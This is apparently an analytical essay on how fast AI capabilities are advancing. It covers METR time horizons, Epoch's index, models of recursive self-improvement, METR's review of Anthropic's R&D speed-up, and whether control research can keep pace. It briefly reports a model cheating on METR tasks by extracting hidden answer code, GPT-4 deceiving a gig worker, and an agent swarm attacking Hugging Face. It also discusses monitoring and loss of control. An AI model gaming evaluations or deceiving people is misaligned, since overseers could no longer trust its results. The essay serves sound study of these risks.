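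The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the human testers were a small and biased sample, and that the tasks lack much of what makes real work hard. They rarely penalize mistakes, seldom require conserving a scarce resource, and never involve other agents. If the human times are too long by the same factor for every task, correcting them would shrink every horizon by that factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. But if the error differs between short and long tasks, the doubling time is wrong too, and nobody can rule this out when so many of the times are estimates.

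METR (2026) did not consider any of its estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon reliable, because the model cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours, when METR counted cheating runs as failures, to more than 270 hours, when it counted them as successes. The range was this wide because the evaluation had so few long tasks. METR still did not think that Sol was far ahead of other frontier models.

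### The November 2026 update

METR has since built a harder test, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

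This roughly fits the older trend. The increase from 16 hours in the spring to about 40 in September is 1.3 doublings, at roughly four months each. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks, the 16 hours was a minimum, and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

METR also added a few tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the failures of research judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found. However, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Judgement seems to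 be improving too, but there are too few tasks to say how fast.

### A second measure

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which does not depend on human working times, combines many benchmarks because no single one is useful for both GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the scores together. If some models have taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second is, so Epoch can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

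On this scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Scores rose about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1, and have risen about 16 a year since GPT-5. Epoch dates the speed-up to around April 2024 and finds a fairly steady 14 to 15 points a year since then. *METR Time Horizons* treats the index as a check on METR's results, because METR tests mostly coding, where developers have concentrated their efforts. The index is broader, and its growth sped up at about the same time as METR's measure.

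The index rises in a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially, but the two measures are roughly consistent because a fixed number of index points corresponds to one doubling of the horizon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points. At 15 points a year, it would double every four months. Both measures rely on tasks with checkable answers, so both could be inaccurate for other work.

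The public record may also lag behind what companies have in-house. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR included unreleased models, and Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks these reveal the change, since the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos followed by the old pace. Naam replies that much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Both may be right, because one company can speed up without the frontier doing so. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful from the published report.

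### How long the tasks are in real work

Ramez Naam's more serious objection is that these trends measure performance on tests rather than on real work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research, Naam calculates that models complete real tasks with 80% success only when the tasks are no longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates based on METR's chart and Epoch's index are 33 and 41 times higher.

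Much of the gap may come from differences in whose working time is measured. METR's times come from people new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own experienced researchers, a task that METR would rate at ten hours could be a one-hour task by OpenAI's measure. Dividing the gap by ten leaves a factor of about three or four, which is less than a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

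But a difference in units would produce a constant gap, and Naam finds that the gap has roughly tripled since June. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some of the underlying figures. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these numbers gives a very rough result, because there are only two points for each month. In that fit, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, a doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

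The same data can therefore support a conclusion of fast growth or near-stagnation. The 80% figure is the less trustworthy of the two because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those used to fit it. If a fixed share of tasks were impossible, that would also keep the figure low however good the models became. Researchers may also give agents harder work as they learn to trust them. Still, a tool that fails one short task in five needs a lot of supervision, which limits what it can do alone.

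If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work doubled every five months, it would reach a working month in spring 2029. That is still soon, though nearly two years later than the earliest date from METR's data.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Exponential growth in a finite world has to end, but the data so far do not show when. METR finds that an exponential fits its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and it has seen no sign of slowing since. However, the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, and tiny changes in the data can greatly change the estimate of where the curve levels off. An argument for a slowdown therefore has to be based on what drives the growth.

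In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* argued that the main way of improving language models, making them larger and training them on more data with more *compute*, or computing power, was already bringing diminishing returns by 2024. It concluded that the models showed "no signs of the exponential improvements" of 2022 and 2023. Returns may well have been diminishing, but later test scores count against that conclusion. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on FrontierMath had risen from about 10% to 25% since January, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, from about 5% to 25%. They found that these gains had come largely without larger training runs.

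Developers had found another way to improve the models, called *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This also eases the shortage of human-written text, because the model learns from its own attempts. As Brookings correctly noted, the method works best where a computer can check the answer, and METR's November results suggest that this limit still matters.

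Reinforcement learning, the new method, also has a limit. While it uses a small part of a company's compute, the company can increase it tenfold at little extra cost. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only as fast as the company's total compute. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. The figures for 2026 show no slowdown, but the prediction could still come true in 2027. Even if it does, the earlier gains will remain. Two years of doubling every three and a half months leave the horizon about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months would have.

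The philosopher Toby Ord attributes recent gains mainly to *inference scaling*, which means letting a model do more computing each time someone uses it. Developers pay for training once, but users pay for inference on every task. If Ord is right, progress will slow when people can no longer afford to keep increasing inference. OpenAI's figures give some support to this view. At list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up 62% in a month. Over 250 working days that would come to $600,000, about the cost of a well-paid engineer, so spending cannot grow at that rate for long. But the price of a given level of ability can also fall. Ord expects appreciable slowing only from 2027, so the results so far do not refute him.

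Money, chips and electricity limit growth more gradually. Training compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, or 80- to 250-fold over four years. Chip prices fall more slowly than that, and *METR Time Horizons* projects that continued scaling after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If advanced AI has not arrived by then, it could take much longer. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle to progress at Anthropic from algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months. METR had little confidence in this judgement, having changed its mind several times during the investigation.

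In 2023, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote with Jacob Browning that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, even if it were trained "until the heat death of the universe". Brookings cites a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

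Later results have neither confirmed nor refuted LeCun's claim about training on language alone, because today's frontier models also train on images and on the results of their own actions. If these models reach advanced AI, his claim could still be true, but it would offer little reassurance. The survey has a similar problem, because researchers who doubt that scaling is enough may still expect someone to find what is missing, as developers did with reinforcement learning.

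### The record of forecasts

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest to predict benchmark scores for June 2022. Forecasters expected about 13% on MATH, which consists of competition problems, and the best model reached 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, they expected 57% and the result was 67.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, also thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

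The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, made the opposite error. Its curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year, but GPT-5's was only 25 minutes in August, as readers of the forum LessWrong noted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). One of them did not see how any model could be eight times better by December. None was, but Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, so the scenario was only a few months early on METR's tests.

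Another reader pointed out that *AI 2027* required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. The benchmark's faulty tests could have kept even an excellent programmer just short of 85%, so this miss means less than it seems to. A more serious problem is Naam's finding that, on real work, the original scenario overstated the length of tasks by a factor of more than a hundred. Zvi, by contrast, considers the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. A single verdict on *AI 2027* would be misleading, because progress can be behind the scenario on one measure and ahead of it on another.

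Forecasts of advanced AI depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, discusses a large survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, thirteen years earlier than in the previous survey, and 2116 for full automation of labour. Slow adoption could hardly explain a 69-year gap if machines were better at everything, so many respondents cannot have thought the two questions through together.

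In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median arrival date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Under their demanding definition, AI would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimated wait had fallen from about 50 years to about five by 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues. By July 2026, the site's forecast for the first general AI system had moved about two years later, to October 2032, even though models had improved quickly.

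Forecasters' past errors do not show which of these dates to trust. A group that underestimated scores on mathematics tests may still be right that the last parts of a research job will take decades, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration. The short-term trend is much better evidence. If it continues, software agents will probably be able to handle a month of well-specified work before 2030, and advanced AI by then is a serious possibility. Calling advanced AI likely by 2030 also requires assuming that judgement will improve almost as fast as coding has, and the evidence for that so far comes from only a handful of tasks.

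## Whether AI that does AI research would speed progress further

The dates in the previous section assume that time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate. But AI systems already do some of the research that produces new AI systems, and if they do more of it, the rate could rise. Suppose, for example, that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before. The 5.75 doublings from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon to a working month would then take a little over 14 months instead of 23. The next 14 doublings would take about five months instead of nearly five years, so people who planned by the steady trend would have much less warning than they expected.

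*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. When each gain comes faster than the one before, people call it an *intelligence explosion*. The mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965, as Conitzer recalls in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design even better ones. Those machines could do the same, and they would leave human intelligence far behind.

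AI that does AI research would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, because improving AI may get harder faster than AI gets better at improving it. I. J. Good, by contrast, thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

### When the loop accelerates

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it says:

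growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training compute. It has risen a great deal since 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. By 2026, the training time needed to match that model had fallen by a factor of 700. *R* is research effort. The exponent *λ* sets how much extra effort helps. If it is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by only 62%, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, the growth rate halves each time *A* doubles, unless research effort grows.

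When people do all the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, better software lets the same computers run more and better researchers, so *R* grows along with *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* in the formula makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates only if *λ* is larger than *β*. The table shows two cases, both with a *β* of 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

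| | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 1.23 times as long | 0.87 times as long |
| First five doublings | 95 months | 46 months |
| Next five doublings | 268 months | 23 months |
| Next five after that | 759 months | 12 months |

With a *λ* of 1.2, *A* becomes infinite in the model after about 93 months. This can't happen in reality, so some limit that the formula leaves out must apply before then. With a *λ* of 0.7, progress keeps slowing down even though machines do all the research and never stop improving, so full automation of AI research is not enough for an explosion.

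Progress diverges if *λ* is greater than *β*, even if *λ* is below 1. With a *λ* of 0.6 and a *β* of 0.5, for example, it still diverges, though it takes about 15 years. A *λ* above 1 would be strange, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress.

Steady progress has required more and more researchers in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which shows that *β* is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues report similar findings for software and AI. Whether *λ* exceeds *β* once AI does the research is much harder to establish, because nobody has yet run a laboratory that way.

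### Human tasks, chips and waiting

The formula treats research as a single kind of work, so enough bad researchers can replace any good one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that, under this assumption, enough first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper instead splits research into many tasks that all have to get done. AI can do some of them, while human researchers concentrate on the rest.

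In his model, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output only so far. If AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is about six times the output of people alone, and if it can do 90%, the ceiling is about 370 times. These figures depend on how well extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another, which he estimates but which is very difficult to measure. If extra work could not make up for a shortage at all, the ceilings would be two and ten times.

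An explosion in this model requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough and the same chips to supply more and more AI labour. Without the second, each newly automated task spreads the existing AI labour more thinly. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return on research that must exceed 1. He estimates the first return at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the second at 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52).

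He then ran simulations that drew each uncertain number at random, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. The figure is close to half because the central estimate sits almost exactly on the threshold, with a wide range on both sides, so it should not be read as a forecast. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where AI efficiency improved slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest. Existing estimates of that rate of improvement differ by a factor of ten.

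Tadepalli also leaves out the chips companies need to train models and run experiments, which probably makes an explosion look too easy. Many ideas for improving a large model can be tested only by training one, and a researcher who thinks fifty times faster still has to wait for the result. On the other hand, he holds the number of chips fixed, while companies keep buying more.

The development cycle adds a further delay, because a better model speeds up research only after its developer has trained, checked and deployed it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the feedback between better models and faster research with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. The number is the boost that a small gain in capability gives to later research, divided by the extra difficulty that the same gain brings. If it is above 1, improvements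 grow from one generation of models to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade.

Even an amplifying loop cannot run faster than its cycle allows. If the number is 1.2 and a new model takes six months to feed back into research, a lead over the expected path needs at least 23 months to double. With a two-month cycle, it needs about eight. The cycle may already be short. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

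### What the laboratories measure

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. More importantly, the index doesn't measure how fast research progresses. If AI did 26% of the tasks at no cost and gave no help with the others, output in Tadepalli's model could rise to at most about 2.2 times its old level. The index can rise much further before it implies a dramatic change of pace.

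OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. In October the success rate on tasks of that length was 35%, so if the same share of successes needed help, the agents finished fewer than one in five tasks alone. "Intern" is a fair name, but OpenAI chose both the definition and the test for meeting it.

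Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. AI-written code is often longer than it needs to be, so the estimate may well be too high. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

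People outside Anthropic estimate smaller productivity gains from AI than its employees do. In a survey by METR (2026), participants said that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. They reported a threefold gain in speed, which is larger than the gain in value because people spend some of the time saved on things that matter less. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls in October that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered them with little thought. Infobae also notes that one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

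Anthropic's overall judgement in its August risk report was that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The factor matters because of a commitment. Once AI lets Anthropic make two years of progress in one, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its own AI development, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

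Anthropic's public wording was more confident than its private wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, so the finding of "no doubling yet" depends on a difference of 0.03 and is not very reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

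### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on this question from outside an AI laboratory. Between 12 August and 29 October, a small team examined test scores for released and unreleased models and data on training compute and staffing. The team also read staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

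The team measured the pace with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR reached its view of the cause largely by ruling out alternatives. Anthropic was using more computing power, but its training compute was not growing any faster than before, so METR was confident that compute did not explain the acceleration. A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not easily have sustained it for a year. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have been about 1.2 without the additional help from AI.

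Most of the gain came from people using AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more. The result is more significant because the doubling came before AI was doing the research on its own.

However, Lorica reports that the 1.9 figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. That drop fits Naam's argument that Anthropic had partly been catching up, since a company can improve quickly by adopting methods its rivals already use, without AI discovering anything. METR also warned that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

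Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. A new method that people invent can therefore speed up progress just as a feedback loop would. But the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, so they do not readily explain a second change of pace in October 2025.

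KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic invited the investigation while preparing to sell shares to the public, and it had the right to redact the report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions and that many of them matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended the redactions by saying that details of the speed-up would give other developers a road map. That reason is sensible, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure.

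METR's researchers probably did not just confirm their own beliefs, since they found twice what they expected. Zvi says that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Whether a faster pace will keep getting faster

If AI doubled the speed of research and the effect then stopped growing, progress would continue at a faster but constant rate. An explosion requires each gain to speed up research again by enough to overcome the growing difficulty of further progress. Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of such a feedback loop. Money and talent can produce rapid growth without one, and a new loop may look like ordinary progress for some time.

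Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They use engineers' reported gains to estimate that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, a little over half of what is needed. This figure has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will reach the threshold soon.

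Naam thinks it is much further away and that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. Much of the gap between the two estimates could come from how AI's help is measured. Participants in METR's survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. The index rose by roughly 15 points over that year, so the gain was about 3% per point, a fifth of what Cunningham and colleagues require. This is only a rough check, because the value of someone's work is not the same as research productivity. Still, it implies that the loop would have to be about 5 times stronger, the low end of Naam's range, and it shows how much the 9% depends on engineers judging their own gains correctly.

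Other sceptics point to rising costs. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of it now takes more research spending than the last. According to the economics newsletter Noahpinion, they conclude from a model of the feedback loop that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their finding is compatible with METR's, because a company can speed up by both spending more and using AI. The effect of rising costs would then appear later, when the company's budget stops growing.

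In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally that accelerating growth over a long period is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. Growth processes usually run into bottlenecks, and in fields such as chess and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only roughly linear gains in performance. This is a strong case against an explosion that continues without limit, but a weaker one against a short explosion. In Burtsev's model, a feedback loop can amplify progress for a while and then die out as the remaining improvements get harder. A two-year burst could be long enough for safety work to fall behind.

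On the other side, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where in about three years models went from failing at simple addition to solving open problems. In both fields, persistence and a knack for connecting distant ideas help, and a computer can check the result. He expects automated researchers to work about ten times faster than people, day and night, and so to do roughly fifty times as much in a week.

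The analogy is only partly right. Checking a proof takes almost no time or computing power, whereas checking an idea about frontier models can take weeks on thousands of chips. A small experiment is faster and needs fewer chips, but someone then has to judge whether its result will hold at full scale. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were bad at this and dropped good ideas after weak trials. If later models have learned to avoid that mistake, Patel's case becomes much stronger.

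In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on how quickly AI might come to automate research. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Pachocki and Clark have access to data that outsiders lack, but they work for companies that benefit when people believe AI is progressing rapidly.

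Their date is in line with the time horizon trend, but it concerns when AI could do the research, which is the condition for *R* to grow with *A*. It does not settle whether *λ* exceeds *β*, so the sceptics could still disagree with this paper about that even if the date proved exactly right.

AI is probably already speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic, but the existing evidence does not show that the speed-up sustains itself. The pace of the public frontier has barely changed, with METR's latest doubling time at 3.6 months, compared with four months earlier in the trend. Still, there is a serious possibility that the wait will be shorter than the steady trend implies. If the whole frontier doubled its pace, as METR measured at Anthropic, and then sped up no further, the wait for an 80% horizon of one working month would fall from 23 months to about a year.

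Acceleration in AI research also might not spread to everything else at the same speed. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving training code, from the broad ones that most of the economy uses. In a June 2026 post that Conitzer quotes, Anthropic made the related point that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". But a system does not need decades of medical data to become much better at programming or at finding weaknesses in other people's software.

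Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, doubts that the explosion deserves so much attention, because steady progress would make AI superhuman in most fields within fairly few years anyway. If he is right, premise 2 can hold without an explosion. The feedback loop then matters mostly for premise 3, because it determines how long people would have to prepare.

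## Whether fast progress leaves too little time to learn control

The core of premise 3 is that if advanced AI arrives sooner than people expected, the work on controlling it has to be ready sooner too. Bengio, Hinton and 23 other researchers made the best-known academic case for this in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024). They argued that companies were putting vast resources into making AI more capable and far less into making it safe, and that systems able to outperform people in many critical fields might arrive within that decade or the next. They asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

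Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came to a similar view two years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed slowing the improvement of frontier models so that safety work could keep up. He said he had changed his mind because AI was playing a growing part in building new AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. He believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment. A slowdown that applied to everyone would also protect the position of the leading companies, including his own. Whatever his motives, whether he is right depends on how much alignment work remains.

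### Counting the years

The argument comes down to a subtraction:

slack = years until advanced AI − years of control research still needed

Suppose that learning to control advanced AI will take ten more years of research at today's pace. If advanced AI is 12 years away, the research will finish two years early, but if it is four years away, the research will finish six years late, even though the problem is equally hard in both cases.

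AI could speed up the research as well. To fit ten years of work into four, it would have to make all of the work go 2.5 times as fast. But some of the work may be impossible to hurry, because legislatures take time to pass laws and some faults in a system appear only after long use. If two of the ten years cannot be shortened, the other eight have to fit into the remaining two, so AI would have to make that work go four times as fast.

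| Years until advanced AI | Speed-up needed if AI can hurry all ten years of work | Speed-up needed if AI cannot hurry two of the ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | none | none |
| 6 | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 5 | 2 times | 2.7 times |
| 4 | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 3 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 2 | 5 times | impossible |

With these invented numbers, having six years instead of four would cut the speed-up that safety research needs from four times to two. More money would speed up the research less than proportionally. If speed grows as effort to the power of 0.7, the exponent used in the previous section, working four times as fast takes about seven times the effort.

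The table also assumes that AI speeds up only safety research. If AI also makes capability work 2.5 times faster, the four years of capability work shrink to 1.6 and the ten years of safety research shrink to four, so safety research still finishes 2.4 years too late. AI closes the gap only if it speeds up safety research more than capability work.

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he distinguishes progress on safety, which reduces the work left to do, from restraint on capability, which allows more time to do it. He adds that people also need to evaluate risk, because otherwise they cannot tell whether they have enough time.

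Nobody can currently tell whether there is enough time to learn to control advanced AI. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ by about two decades. The number of years of control research still needed is even less certain, because nobody has a list of problems whose solution would be enough. Estimates of how much of that research AI could speed up, and by how much, are also guesses.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Amodei is asking for far too little. His *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Both men expect rapid progress in AI, but they disagree about how much work on control is left, which graphs of capability can't show.

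### Whether control has a finish line

The subtraction makes sense only if the research has an end. Lifland thinks of it as having one, and wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. OpenAI's practice looks more like maintenance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how the company combines monitoring, alignment and security, and adapts all three to each system. Ordinary computer security is also ongoing work that nobody expects to finish, and banks still operate online.

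If control is like computer security, it depends on whether safeguards improve as fast as the models do. Fast progress is still harmful because it gives developers less time to learn from one model before the next arrives. But a developer whose safeguards fall behind can catch up by slowing down for a few months. Amodei's proposal fits this picture best. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls it the "operational excellence theory of alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

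Maintenance works as long as people can detect faults while they can still repair them. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, hopes to ensure this through monitoring and by keeping aligned AI systems ahead of misaligned ones. According to Mowshowitz, Barak expects the current path to end in a quick loss of control. His alternative would work only if something limited how fast AI improves, and he has not found a good way to impose such a limit. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, write in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

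The maintenance view is more convincing for advanced AI than for superintelligence. Human experts can check much of what an expert-level system does, and its faults will probably resemble those of the models before it. This counts against the basic form of Premise 3, which concerns only advanced AI. However, if expert-level systems greatly speed up AI research, superintelligence could soon follow, and safeguards that depend on experts checking the work would no longer be enough.

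### Whether the work can start before the systems exist

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one. He writes that the question then was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He says those models could not act coherently as agents or deceive in significant ways, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This understates their abilities a little, since testers had already prompted GPT-4 to deceive a gig worker. But he is surely right that there is far more to study in the models of 2026.

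If useful research on control can't start until there are models worth studying, an early pause helps very little. It delays those models along with the dangerous ones, so the time between them stays the same. A pause helps most once models are realistic enough to learn from but not yet capable enough to be dangerous. That period may be short, and people may recognise it only afterwards.

Still, some safety research on primitive systems has proved useful for later ones. In the 2017 paper *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which behaviour was better. Five years later, OpenAI used a version of this method to train ChatGPT. But researchers couldn't have used the simulated robots to study how a chatbot flatters its users.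 Early work can produce a useful method, but researchers may not be able to find out where it fails until the more advanced systems exist.

### Whether a slowdown stores up a later jump

Another objection is that a slowdown might only postpone progress, which would then come all at once. Suppose governments banned larger training runs for two years while factories kept making chips. If the computing power available for training grew fourfold a year during the ban, companies could train with 16 times as much when it ended. They might then skip the intermediate models that people would have learned from. In the worst case, advanced AI would arrive as soon as it would have without the ban, and with less warning.

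This is a strong objection to limiting only training runs. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. Lifland and his colleagues modelled a six-week delay during which the company's other research continued, and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland suspects the true figure is a little higher, but on this estimate the company would make up more than nine-tenths of the lost time.

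The objection is weaker against limits that also slow research. Lifland favours capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which would slow the discovery of new methods and not just their use in large models. Such a cap would be harder to enforce than a ban on very large training runs, because small experiments are easier to hide. The objection is also weaker if governments lift a limit in stages, or if the slowdown is long, since companies buy chips they expect to use and fewer would sit unused.

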